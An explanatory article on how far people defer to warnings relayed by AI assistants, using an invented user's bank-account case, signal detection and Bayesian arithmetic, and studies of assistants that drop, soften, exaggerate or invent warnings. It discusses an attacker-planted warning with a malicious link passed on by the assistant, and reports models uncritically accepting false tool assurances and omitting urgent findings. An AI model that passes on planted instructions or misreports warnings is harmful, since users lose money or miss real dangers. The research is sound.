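# How Much People Defer to Warnings Passed On by AI Assistants

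## What does it mean to defer to a warning passed on by an assistant?

AI assistants are computer programs that do tasks for people who instruct them in ordinary language. Most now run on large language models. Many read their users' mail, watch bank accounts and health data, or run software jobs, and they send a message when something looks wrong. Such a message is a relayed warning, meaning one that reaches the user through the assistant, whether it began with another system, a person, a document or the assistant itself. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technology, have long studied how much people believe warnings from machines and how much they should. Pilots, nurses and plant operators used automatic alarms well before language models existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from research on their use of those alarms.

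In an invented case, Marta has given an assistant access to her mail and her bank account. It messages her that there are signs someone has broken into the account, and that she should use the link provided to move her savings to a new account at once. Marta is tired, the message is well written, and the assistant has been right about other things. She could also open the bank's own app, or ring the number on the back of her card, and know within perhaps ten minutes whether anything is wrong.

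### The claim and the instruction

Marta can accept two things in this message: the claim that there is a problem, and the instruction to move her savings through the link. Someone may really have her password, but the assistant may have copied the link from an email the thief wrote. In that case, she would be right to believe the claim and wrong to follow the instruction. If instead nobody has broken in and the assistant only tells her to change her password, the claim is false, but acting on it takes her only a few minutes.

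So the harm depends a good deal on the instruction, and a person unsure about the claim can often find a third action that makes sense whether or not the claim is true. For example, ringing the bank is useful if the account is under attack and does little harm if it isn't.

Even before language models, a warning about a real danger could come with wrong advice. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a flight-simulator study in which an engine was on fire and an automated checklist told the pilots to shut down the other one. It also cites review evidence that people are more prone to follow an aid uncritically when it recommends a specific action than when it only helps them analyse the situation. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that language models' answers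 can be partly correct. This makes such mixtures of real danger and wrong advice more likely.

### The vocabulary

To defer to a warning is to believe or follow it without checking it against other evidence. Marta defers if she goes straight from the message to the link. If she opens the app, finds a payment she never made and then blocks the account, she acts on the warning without deferring to it.

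Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. *Automation bias*, a study of pilots in computerised cockpits by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, gives the classic wording. It describes errors that arise when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental short cut). Jovchevski and colleagues add the condition that contrary evidence must have been available to the person. Under that condition, a pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction shows the bias if the correct reading was on the panel, but has simply received bad information if there was no such reading.

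Jovchevski and colleagues also separate a weak form of the bias from a strong one. In the weak form, Marta never opens the bank's app. In the strong form, she opens it, sees nothing odd, and moves her savings anyway because she trusts the assistant's judgment over what she has just seen. They use the word "deference" only for the strong form. The wider sense, which covers both forms, suits warnings better because experiments often record only what people did, and there is little evidence on whether those who went wrong overlooked the contrary information or discounted it.

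A person is complacent when she monitors an automated system less closely than its actual reliability justifies. Marta would be complacent if she stopped reading her bank statements even though the assistant misses some thefts. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed research on complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two overlap, that attention is central to both, and that both occur in experts as well as beginners.

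Deferring to an automated aid can lead to two kinds of error. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, defines an omission error as failing to notice a problem because the aid didn't detect it. A commission error is following a wrong directive or warning, either without verifying it or despite contradictory information.

A second pair of terms, from Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, describes behaviour, whether or not it is right. Compliance is acting as if there is a problem when a warning is given. Reliance is acting as if all is well when no warning is given. Meyer's earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), had hinted that these might be separate dimensions of trust, and *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes them as somewhat independent, with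 different factors affecting each. Marta, for example, might act on every message and still read her statements each week. Or she might ignore the messages as nagging and never look at a statement either, assuming that a real theft would bring something more dramatic.

| What the assistant does | State of the account | What Marta does | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns | Break-in | Protects the account | Compliance, rightly |
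| Warns | Break-in | Follows a harmful instruction | Commission error |
| Warns | Break-in | Ignores the message | True warning ignored |
| Warns | No break-in | Moves her savings | Commission error |
| Warns | No break-in | Checks, then leaves things alone | False warning caught |
| Sends nothing | Break-in | Notices nothing | Omission error |
| Sends nothing | No break-in | Carries on as usual | Reliance, rightly |

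Most research on AI advice uses "reliance" differently, to mean following the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. In Meyer's terms, both concern compliance. The narrow sense of reliance is worth keeping for warnings, because the absence of a warning also gives the user information.

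### Trust is an attitude, deference is behaviour

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as an attitude, specifically the expectation that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Trust influences what people do but doesn't determine it. A person's beliefs about the machine shape her trust, which shapes her intention, and she acts on that intention only if time, effort and circumstances allow.

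A person can believe a warning without acting on it, or act on it without believing it. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) gave more credence to their teachers than to AI systems but turned to the AI more, because asking it was socially easier. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom had a low opinion of the programs that predict reoffending but preferred to use them because doing so lowered the professional risk of their decisions. Marta might likewise doubt the message but obey it because she would feel foolish if she ignored it and lost the money.

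In a sharper example from Skitka's NASA report, eighty students performed a simulated flying task, keeping a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges were always right. The aid's directives were correct 94% of the time, but the students' average estimate was about 82%, so if anything they underrated it. Six times, the aid told them to do something that the instruments contradicted. They followed it an average of 3.92 times, and nearly a quarter of them followed it all six times. They gave their estimates at the end of the session, after they had a chance to notice errors, so their opinion of the aid may have been higher while they were working. Still, nobody could have predicted their behaviour from their estimates.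 Raees and Papangelis similarly conclude from their review that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people use AI advice well.

Trust is usually considered warranted when it matches how often the source is right in the situation at hand. Lee and See call this match calibration, with overtrust meaning too much trust and distrust meaning too little. They note that a person can trust a single function of a machine. Marta may have good reason to trust her assistant to spot an unusual payment but very little reason to trust its advice about what to do next. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes a stricter standard from the older literature, under which the system's trustworthiness must also cause the trust. By that standard, Marta's trust is not warranted if it rests on the assistant's pleasant manner, even if the assistant happens to be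 accurate.

### When deference does harm

Deference is harmful when it leaves the user worse off than she would have been if she had relied on her own judgment or on a check she could reasonably make. Finding out whether a warning is true takes time, effort and skill, sometimes more than the user has. Jovchevski and colleagues criticize deference but accept that it can be rational when a system clearly outperforms people at a task they cannot verify, or could verify only by spending an unreasonable amount of time. That exception doesn't cover Marta, who has savings at stake and could check the warning with a ten-minute phone call.

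The opposite failure is to ignore a true warning. Lee and See, following earlier work, call this disuse, and give the example of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Other researchers use the term algorithm aversion for when people discount a program's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even though it does better than they do. If someone really is emptying Marta's account, she loses as much by ignoring the warning as she would by following a bad link.

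We need a count over many warnings to tell which failure is the bigger problem, because single stories are a poor guide. A person can defer to an excellent source for good reasons and lose money on the one occasion it is wrong, or obey a terrible source and get lucky.

### Two rates

Any study of the subject should measure both how often people act on true warnings and how often they act on false ones. The first rate should be high and the second low. Either rate alone can mislead, because a person can get a perfect score on the first by obeying every warning, or on the second by ignoring every warning. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that tests of how well people check AI-assisted work must count the correct statements people wrongly change as well as the errors they catch, since counting only the errors caught rewards suspicion. Of the 22 experiments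 in Raees and Papangelis's review, 13 measured over-reliance as such, while only 8 measured under-reliance.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the second figure adds. It analysed more than 41,000 judgments from ten datasets, including skin-lesion diagnoses, deepfake videos and news headlines, and looked at cases where the AI disagreed with a person's first judgment. People switched to the AI's answer 20% of the time when it was wrong and only 34% of the time when it was right. Because this gap is small, the 80% rejection rate for wrong advice is weak evidence of healthy scepticism. The main problem in these data was that people ignored good advice.

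Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell signals from noise, turns the two rates into two more informative numbers. Write H for the share of true warnings a person acts on and F for the share of false ones. Then

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)  and  c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)],

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, along the normal curve. The first number, d′, measures how well the person tells true warnings from false ones, and zero means not at all. The second, c, measures how much persuading she needs before she acts. Suppose Marta acts on 90% of true warnings and 30% of false ones, while her brother acts on 60% and 5%. Her d′ is 1.8 and his is 1.9, so they are about equally good judges. Her c is −0.4 and his is 0.7: he is simply more reluctant. Which of them has the better setting depends on how common break-ins are and what each mistake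 costs, and that takes a separate calculation. The pair of rates from Berger and colleagues gives a d′ of only about 0.4.

The first rate also needs a baseline, because people may notice the problem without any help. On the 88 events where Skitka's aid gave correct directions, students who had the aid responded correctly 94% of the time, and students without it managed 82% just by watching the instruments. The aid therefore added 12 or 13 points. But students also followed 65% of its wrong directives. They made more omission errors too, missing an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Despite these errors, the group with the aid did better over the whole session, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84.

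### Where the evidence comes from

None of the four main bodies of research quite matches Marta's situation. Cockpit studies put trained professionals into realistic emergencies, but a pilot knows the instruments and has practised the response. In clinical studies, the computer usually advises on a case the doctor is already examining, so the doctor is deciding whether to change a judgment. Marta was not looking at her account until the message came. Laboratory monitoring tasks give the cleanest figures, since the experimenter decides which warnings are true, but the participants are often students with nothing at stake, and the warning is a light or a line of text.

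Studies of language models examine the most relevant technology, but often in situations least like receiving a warning. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with a model. When nobody told them the correct answers, a model that was consistently wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time. That result is worrying for advice, but a physics puzzle is not urgent and does not involve people's own money. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, tested warnings by having 114 people monitor four simulated drones while an assistant announced problems aloud. Every alert was truthful, however, so the experiment cannot measure the second rate. Logs of real conversations record what users say next but, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes, largely do not show what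 users believe or later decide. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, often on tasks outside their experience.

A relayed warning also differs from those in the older experiments because the assistant may itself have relied too readily on another system. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) applies the concepts of automation bias to language models that look for security holes in software, and examines whether they rely too heavily on a scanning tool's assurances. If Marta's assistant accepted a fraud filter's alert without checking it, the warning on her screen already reflects one act of deference before she makes her own decision.

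## What can an assistant do to a warning before the user sees it?

A warning about Marta's account might start in her bank's fraud filter, a program that compares each sign-in with her habits. The bank turns the filter's result into an email. Her assistant reads that email along with forty others, decides whether to mention it, and if so writes a sentence or two about it, which is all Marta sees.

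Suppose the bank wrote: "A device we don't recognise tried to sign in at 02:14. This may have been you. If not, call the number on your card." The assistant could change this notice in at least six ways.

| What happens to the warning | What Marta might read |
|---|---|
| Dropped | "Your sister wrote about Sunday. Nothing else needs a reply." |
| Softened | "Your bank sent a routine security update." |
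| Exaggerated | "Someone has broken into your bank account." |
| Invented | "£900 has left your account." |
| Stripped of its source | "There may have been an unusual sign-in to your account." |
| Stripped of its uncertainty | "Your bank says a stranger tried to sign in last night." |

Several of these changes can happen at once. The exaggerated version, for example, also leaves out the source and the word "may". These changes can happen without an attacker, but an attacker who plants a false warning can take advantage of all of them.

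### Accepting what another system reports

Before it writes anything, the assistant has to decide how much to trust the fraud filter. *Trusting the Tool*, published in October 2026, tested this kind of decision on computer code. The researchers took pairs of functions from real C and C++ programs, each pair made up of a version with a security hole and a repaired version. Language models were given the code along with notes from a scanning program, and had to judge each version safe or vulnerable.

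Some of the notes were true. Others were false assurances, which described a safety check the code lacked, or false alarms, which denied the existence of a check the code contained. A careful reader of the function could refute either kind. The study covered 916 pairs, 11 model configurations from four vendors and 16,572 audits.

The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the holes when it had true notes, but only 64% when it had false assurances about the same operations. Four of the seven models that the researchers tested later lost between 13 and 19 points. False alarms didn't significantly lower accuracy in any configuration. They raised the share of repaired functions that deepseek-chat correctly cleared from 67% to 79%, apparently because the alarms prompted the model to look for the check, which it then found.

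To compare the two effects, the researchers measured how far each kind of false note moved the verdicts in its own direction:

A = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)].

The first bracket covers functions with a hole and the second covers repaired ones. A model that followed both kinds of false note equally would score zero. The seven later models averaged 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.24. The researchers had written down this prediction before running them.

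The models seem to investigate alarms but accept assurances without checking them. In its answers, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the sets of notes with false alarms, but only 28% of those with false assurances. When asked in a separate step to check each note against the code, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. So it could usually identify both kinds of false note, but often didn't check the assurances unless asked.

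When asked to be sceptical in that separate step, the model also rejected 45% of the true concerns, so an assistant that treated its sources this way could throw out real warnings. But in the full procedure, where the model received the check's results before giving its verdict, deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances rose from 54% to 66% on new functions, and its accuracy with true notes stayed the same. A second model gained six points, which could be chance. Simply rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% on the first batch of functions but only from 38% to 45% on another.

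If the pattern holds in banking, Marta's assistant would investigate the filter's alarms but accept its all-clears. She would hear nothing about a theft the filter missed, and might feel safer because two systems were checking. But the pattern may not hold fully. The models in the study could see the code, whereas an assistant usually can't inspect a bank's sign-in records, so it might not catch the false alarms either. Nine of the eleven configurations also ran with the models' built-in reasoning mode switched off.

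### Leaving the warning out

An assistant may also read a warning but not pass it on because the user asked about something else. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested this with 64 constructed descriptions of medical scans. Each included a lung nodule and a second, more urgent finding, such as air trapped in the chest under pressure. Shin gave four models each description under three instructions: to report all significant findings, to work up the nodule in detail, or to report only the nodule.

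When told to report everything, the models mentioned the urgent finding almost every time. When told to work up the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the urgent finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When told to report only the nodule, none of them mentioned the urgent finding.

That last result proves little by itself, since the models did as they were told. The middle result is more worrying. A request for a detailed work-up doesn't forbid the model from mentioning other conditions, and any doctor who made it would want to know that the patient might be dying of something else. The answers would not have made the doctor suspicious either, because the models completed the work-up in 91% of cases. People have the same weakness. Shin cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla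 in the scans.

Larger models did not reliably do better. On a subset of 24 descriptions, GPT-5 left out the urgent finding in every usable answer, though only nine answers to the work-up request were usable. Gemini 2.5 Pro left it out nearly every time. Claude Opus 4.8 included it in 83% to 96% of cases, and stayed at 96% even when the instructions counted mentioning it as a failure. Shin suspects that companies differ in how they weigh following instructions against reporting dangers when they train their models, but did not test this.

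Short answers were especially likely to omit the urgent finding. Answers to a single narrow question about the nodule averaged 189 characters, compared with 1,770 for an open request, and almost never included it. Claude Haiku 4.5's inclusion rate recovered from 0% to 88% as the number of questions rose from one to three and its answers grew longer, but the OpenAI models' rates stayed at zero. This is a concern for assistants that send one-line notifications. The effect was weaker in a parallel set of driving scenarios, where the hazards stood out more, which suggests that assistants are most likely to omit quietly worded warnings.

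Shin also tried having a second model check the first model's report against the original description for missing critical information. The second model restored the urgent finding in all 24 cases. On 24 descriptions with no urgent finding, it raised a needless alert three times but never made up an emergency.

Shin ran these small tests in June 2026 on texts built from templates, with language models judging the answers, and companies have released stronger models since then. Email also differs from a scan report. An assistant may be less likely to overlook a bank's notice that arrives as a separate email than a clause in a paragraph about a nodule, but it may also never open that email.

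### Changing how serious it sounds

An assistant that passes on a warning can still make it sound milder or more alarming. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) at the University of California San Diego had language models summarise media interviews and Amazon reviews of electronics for *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*. Another model labelled each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the summary's label differed from the original's in 26.42% of cases.

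An earlier version of the work, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues' *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), reports the direction of the changes. Depending on the model, 8.9% to 13.1% of the interview summaries turned a negative original into a neutral one, and 7.3% to 8.6% turned a neutral original into a negative one. Softening was slightly more common than sharpening, though possibly only because many of the interviews were negative to begin with. Less than 1% of the summaries turned a negative original into a positive one.

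Tone is only a rough measure of severity, because a calm sentence can report a serious danger. One of the paper's reviewers objected that the method gives a single label to texts that mix good and bad points. Most of the models were old and small, but two newer ones that Alessa and colleagues added in reply to the reviewers did worse. They changed the tone of interviews in 42% and 46% of summaries.

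Where a warning appears in the text may also matter. In about 10% of cases, the summary resembled the opening third of the original noticeably more than the middle third. If a bank's email opens with a paragraph about its new app and puts the security notice after it, the summary may be about the app.

UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* tested how these distortions affect readers. Seventy people read either original product reviews or summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, against 52% for the originals. The study deliberately used summaries with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive, so an average summary would presumably have less effect. The participants also weren't spending their own money. But like Marta, those who read a summary had no original to compare it with. If a glowing summary can make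 people willing to buy a headset that the reviewer disliked, a bland one can probably lead them to ignore a notice from the bank.

### Apple's false news alerts

The best-known relay failures come from iPhones. Apple's notification summaries use a small language model on the phone to condense each app's alerts. According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, some readers received a false summary saying that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) noted a second case, in which a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu became "Netanyahu arrested". In the table's terms, the first summary is an invention and the second an exaggeration.

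The BBC complained to Apple in December 2024. The following month, after more false alerts, including one that Luke Littler had won a darts championship that he hadn't yet won, Apple promised an update to make clearer when a text was a summary, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Update Will Add Clarification to Prevent Fake Headline Confusion* (2025). heise online's *Confusing AI summaries* explains that the only sign until then had been an icon showing an arrow and two lines of text. Critics thought a label was not enough, and Apple soon switched off summaries for news and entertainment apps. It kept them for other apps but put them in italics.

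News summaries returned later in 2025 with iOS 26. AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* quotes the warning Apple put in red beside the setting: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." Each summary also has a footer naming Apple Intelligence as its author. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* reports that its writer used to see about one wrong summary a week, couldn't recall any since the return, and found no reports of new trouble. This is encouraging, but it relies on one person's memory, and Apple has said little about what it changed.

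A more systematic test suggests that the problem persists. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) tested Apple's on-device model on 900 ambiguous descriptions of social situations, and in 15% of cases the model added an association that the text did not contain. A Google model a third of its size did so in 6%. In another 70,000 descriptions of people at work, it was unclear whom a pronoun referred to, but 77% of the summaries still assigned it to one person.

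Of the results in these studies, the pronoun result comes closest to measuring lost uncertainty. The pronoun was unclear in the original, and the summary gave it a definite meaning. An assistant might similarly turn "this may have been you" into a claim that it was someone else. But an unclear pronoun is not the same as an explicit "may", and none of these studies counted how often summaries drop that word.

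### Guessing to fill a gap

An assistant that relays a warning often adds information, such as what an error code means, whether a payment looks normal or which number to call. If it doesn't know, it can say so or guess. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures the tendency to guess with AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model got wrong or declined. A model that got 20 questions wrong and declined another 20 would have a rate of 50%.

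In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even the newer model guessed wrongly on about half of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. A model can get a low rate without knowing much, by declining nearly every question it can't answer. The lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* in September was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

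The rate suggests how readily a model answers when it doesn't know, which matters most when the original warning is vague and the user wants details. It doesn't measure how often assistants invent warnings. The test asks for facts from memory, while an assistant relaying a warning has the original message to work from, and a wrong answer to a quiz question is different from a false alert that nobody asked for.

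Guessing can also make an assistant dismiss a real warning, since warnings tend to concern events too recent to be in the model's training data. Alessa and colleagues asked models to judge true and negated versions of news items. On events after the end of their training data, the models hallucinated 60.33% of the time. Recency doesn't fully explain the errors, though. In the earlier version of the study, Llama-3-8B judged both versions correctly for 21% of the recent items and 26% of the older ones, while tossing a coin for each answer would give 25%. Alessa told Live Science, in *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, that a model may state that an event never happened if it took place after training. Without a web search, it might tell Marta that last week's product recall was a hoax.

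### One voice for many sources

Before Marta had an assistant, her bank's notices appeared in its app, her sister phoned sounding worried, and fraudulent emails often had a strange address and bad spelling. These differences were imperfect cues to who was warning her and how seriously to take them. An assistant that rewrites every warning in the same tidy prose removes most of these cues, including the spelling mistakes in fraudulent emails.

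The cues that remain can also mislead. Apple's false headlines appeared beside the logos of the news organisations, so readers had reason to trust them as they would trust the BBC, and to blame the BBC when they turned out to be wrong. The case for labels that name both the source and the summariser is that users who know software wrote the text would at least know to doubt the software.

When an assistant leaves out the source of a warning, it is harder for the user to learn whom to trust. Artificial Analysis (2025) found when it launched its test that even two models with similar overall scores can reach them in different ways, one by guessing less and the other by knowing more. The sources behind an assistant vary far more than that. Suppose the bank's alerts are right nine times in ten, and the warnings Marta's cousin forwards are right one time in ten. If both arrive in the assistant's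 voice, she can only judge them as a group, so she will trust her cousin's warnings too much and the bank's too little.

Marta may also count the same evidence twice. The fraud filter flags a sign-in, the bank emails her about it, and the bank's app sends a notification. If her assistant reports "several signs of a break-in," she may mistake one uncertain alert for three independent ones. Reassurance has the same problem. When the assistant writes that her account looks fine, she can't tell whether it checked her payments or just repeated the filter's result.

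## How much weight should a warning get?

Marta usually can't see how her assistant arrived at a warning, so she has to judge it partly by the share of such warnings that turn out to be true, called the predictive value. This depends on both how good the monitor is and how common the problem is, and it can be surprisingly low for rare problems.

### How many warnings are true

Take some invented figures. In any given week there is a 0.5% chance that someone breaks into Marta's account, or about one break-in every four years. The bank's fraud filter flags 95% of the weeks with a break-in (its hit rate) and 2% of the weeks without one (its false-alarm rate). Write b for the base rate, h for the hit rate and f for the false-alarm rate. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence,

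P(break-in | warning) = bh / [bh + (1 − b)f] = 0.00475 / (0.00475 + 0.0199) ≈ 0.19.

About 19% of the filter's warnings are true, even though the filter is right about 98% of the time. There are 199 quiet weeks for every week with a break-in, so even a small error rate on quiet weeks produces more false warnings than true ones.

Now add the assistant. Suppose it loses 2% of the filter's warnings, true and false alike, and adds a warning of its own in 1% of the weeks when it would otherwise have sent nothing. Over 10,000 weeks, the counts are:

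| | Break-in | No break-in | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weeks | 50 | 9,950 | 0.5% |
| Filter warns | 47.5 | 199 | 19% |
| Assistant passes the warning on | 46.6 | 195 | 19% |
| Assistant adds a warning | 0.03 | 97.5 | almost none |
| Marta sees a warning | 46.6 | 292.6 | 14% |

The lost warnings don't change the predictive value, because the assistant loses true and false ones in the same proportion. Their only effect is that Marta misses more break-ins. The predictive value drops from 19% to 14% because of the warnings the assistant invents, even though it invents them in only 1% of silent weeks.

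The base rate matters even more. If Marta typed her password into a strange website yesterday, the chance of a break-in this week might be 5% instead of 0.5%. The same warning from the same assistant would then be true about 62% of the time. Marta may know about the website when the filter has no record of it, so what she knows can change how much weight she should give the warning.

### When to act

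A 14% chance may still be enough. Let q be the chance that the problem is real, L the loss that acting would prevent, and C the cost of acting. Marta should act when

qL > C, or equivalently when q > C/L.

If Marta doesn't stop a break-in, suppose she would lose the equivalent of 20 hours of her time in money and trouble. By ignoring a warning, she would then lose an average of 0.137 × 20, or about 2.7 hours. If she can protect the account by spending an hour changing her password and ordering a new card, she should do it. She would be right to act on any warning with more than a 5% chance of being true, even though most of the warnings she acted on would be false.

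If she can only protect herself by freezing the account, which would make her rent and other payments fail, acting might take her 5 hours. The threshold then rises to 25%, so a 14% chance isn't enough to justify freezing the account on the warning alone.

The low threshold for acting on a warning when little is lost by responding helps explain behavior in one experiment that might otherwise look like blind obedience. In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton had sixty students steer a simulated mining drill, which earned them three minerals a second. A tone told them when a cart in a hidden window was supposedly ready. Each student had one of four automated aids, which were equally good at telling ready carts from unready ones but differed in how readily they sounded the tone. The most cautious aid sounded it for 67% of ready carts and 3% of unready ones, and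 the least cautious for 91% and 15%. Whichever aid they had, students responded to nearly all the tones, about 97% on average.

A ready cart was worth 100 minerals, and the students could look at it before they responded. A two-second look would lose them six minerals, so looking was worthwhile if more than 6% of the tones were true. Most tones were true in all four groups. Zuniga and colleagues also thought the students took so little notice of the false-alarm rate because they lost so little by looking. But the students were checking the tones, which is different from deferring to them.

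### What a check is worth

Marta can also check before she acts. Imagine a perfect check, one that always shows whether there has been a break-in. She would then pay for protection only when she needed it, at an average cost of qC. Without the check, the best she can do is choose the cheaper of ignoring the warning and acting on it. The check is therefore worth

min(qL, C) − qC.

If a call to the bank settles whether the warning is true, it saves her an expected 2.75 − 0.69, or about 2 hours, when the advice is a 5-hour freeze, and 1 − 0.14, or about 0.86 hours, when it is a 1-hour password change. The call takes ten minutes, or 0.17 hours, so she should make it in both cases. Changing the password at once is better than ignoring the warning, but calling first is better still, unless the bank's line is closed or the delay would let a thief take more.

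Real checks are sometimes wrong. If a check gives the right answer 90% of the time whether or not there has been a break-in, an all-clear lowers the chance of one from 14% to 1.7%, and a bad result raises it to 59%. With the 5-hour freeze, this check is worth about 1.4 hours.

An imperfect check is useful only if its result could change what Marta does. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves this for AI agents deciding whether to act on stored information, and the same arithmetic applies here. If she would lose only 8 hours to a break-in, even a bad result wouldn't justify the freeze, because 59% of 8 hours is less than the 5 hours she would lose by freezing the account. If she would lose 300 hours, she should freeze the account even after an all-clear, because her expected loss would still be slightly more than 5 hours. The check can help only when the possible loss is between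 about 8.5 and 290 hours, and even then its benefit must outweigh the effort of checking.

Higher stakes make checking more worthwhile only up to a point. Once the loss is large enough that Marta would act without checking, a perfect check can save her only the time that needless action would take. The value of the check then stays at (1 − q)C, or about 4.3 hours for the freeze, however large the loss becomes.

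A person can also check a warning more or less thoroughly. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who chooses how much effort to put into verifying an AI's output, where each extra bit of effort catches fewer additional errors and is at least as burdensome as the last. Under those conditions it often makes sense to check a little. Marta might check the bank's app for a minute and ring the bank only if something looks odd, although the app might not show a thief who has signed in but hasn't yet taken anything.

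### What the calculation takes for granted

The sums assume that acting prevents the whole loss, that Marta can measure the costs on one scale, and that earlier false alarms haven't changed how she reacts to the next warning. They also assume that she knows the rates, which she almost certainly doesn't. At these rates she would see fewer than two warnings a year and about one true warning every four years, so she could use the assistant for a decade without learning whether 14% or 40% of its warnings were true.

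A published accuracy figure would be of limited help. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) assumes that users may see an AI system's overall record but cannot see how reliable it is on their particular task. An assistant that summarises 98% of emails correctly might do much worse on bank notices. Marta can still use the rule roughly, by asking whether the chance is nearer 1% or 50% and whether the advice would take little effort to follow. With the one-hour password change, she would make the same choice at any predictive value above 5%, so she doesn't need a precise figure.

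Even people who get plenty of feedback can give a warning the wrong weight. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler showed sixty students blurred grids of digits and asked whether each contained a 3, which counted as a "threat". In some blocks, an automated red or green cue first indicated whether there was a threat. The students learned after every picture whether they had been right. In the groups with the better cues, a student who simply obeyed the cue would have had a d′ (the measure of how well someone tells the two cases apart) of 3.03. The students, who had both the cue and the picture, scored 2.05 in the first block with cues and 2.39 in the second, so they would have done better by deferring more.

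The conditions of that experiment favoured deference, since threats appeared in half the pictures and both kinds of mistake were equally bad. Marta's problem is rarer, and one kind of mistake would be much worse for her than the other, so the result doesn't mean she should obey her assistant. It does show that people can make serious mistakes by trusting their own eyes too much.

### When the advice is the attack

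The rule qL > C assumes that the downside of acting is known and limited. A planted warning breaks that assumption, because the attacker wants Marta to follow the advice, and following it causes the damage.

Suppose the message tells her to move her savings through a link, and that losing the savings would be equivalent to losing 400 hours of work. If using the link takes an hour and a is the chance that an attacker planted it, her expected loss from using it is 1 + 400a hours. When a is 1%, she can expect to lose 5 hours, already too much for a warning with a 14% chance of being true. When a is 10%, she can expect to lose 41 hours, twice the loss from the break-in she is trying to stop.

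At that point, a better estimate of q can't make the link worth the risk. Even if Marta were certain that someone had broken in, she would be risking 41 hours to save 20. The attacker may have broken in to make the warning convincing. An attacker can also copy the style of genuine warnings, so the false message has the same features that usually raise her estimate.

If Marta rings the number on her card, the bank can tell her whether the claim is true and protect her account without the link. The call is an independent check only if the attacker doesn't control the number, so she can't rely on one given in the same message. Asking the assistant "are you sure?" may only make it reread the attacker's email. When following an instruction could empty her account, an independent way to act helps her more than a more accurate estimate of whether the warning is true.

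### Better judgment or just more caution?

People who want to reduce harmful deference often try to make users more sceptical. Whether that helps depends on whether it improves d′, a user's ability to tell sound warnings from false ones, or only raises c, the amount of persuading she needs before she acts. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this distinction from signal detection theory to people who supervise AI systems.

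Recall that Marta, who acts on 90% of true warnings and 30% of false ones, is about as good a judge as her more reluctant brother, who acts on 60% and 5%. With 14% of warnings true, their average costs per warning, counting both needless actions and break-ins they fail to stop, are:

| Cost of acting | Marta | Her brother |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.66 hours | 1.22 hours |
| 5 hours | 2.19 hours | 1.73 hours |

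A course that taught Marta to behave like her brother would reduce her losses when acting is expensive and nearly double them when it is cheap. It would cut her commission errors in both cases.

Signal detection theory also gives the best setting. Adapted to warnings, the formula in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* becomes

β* = [(1 − q)/q] × [C/(L − C)].

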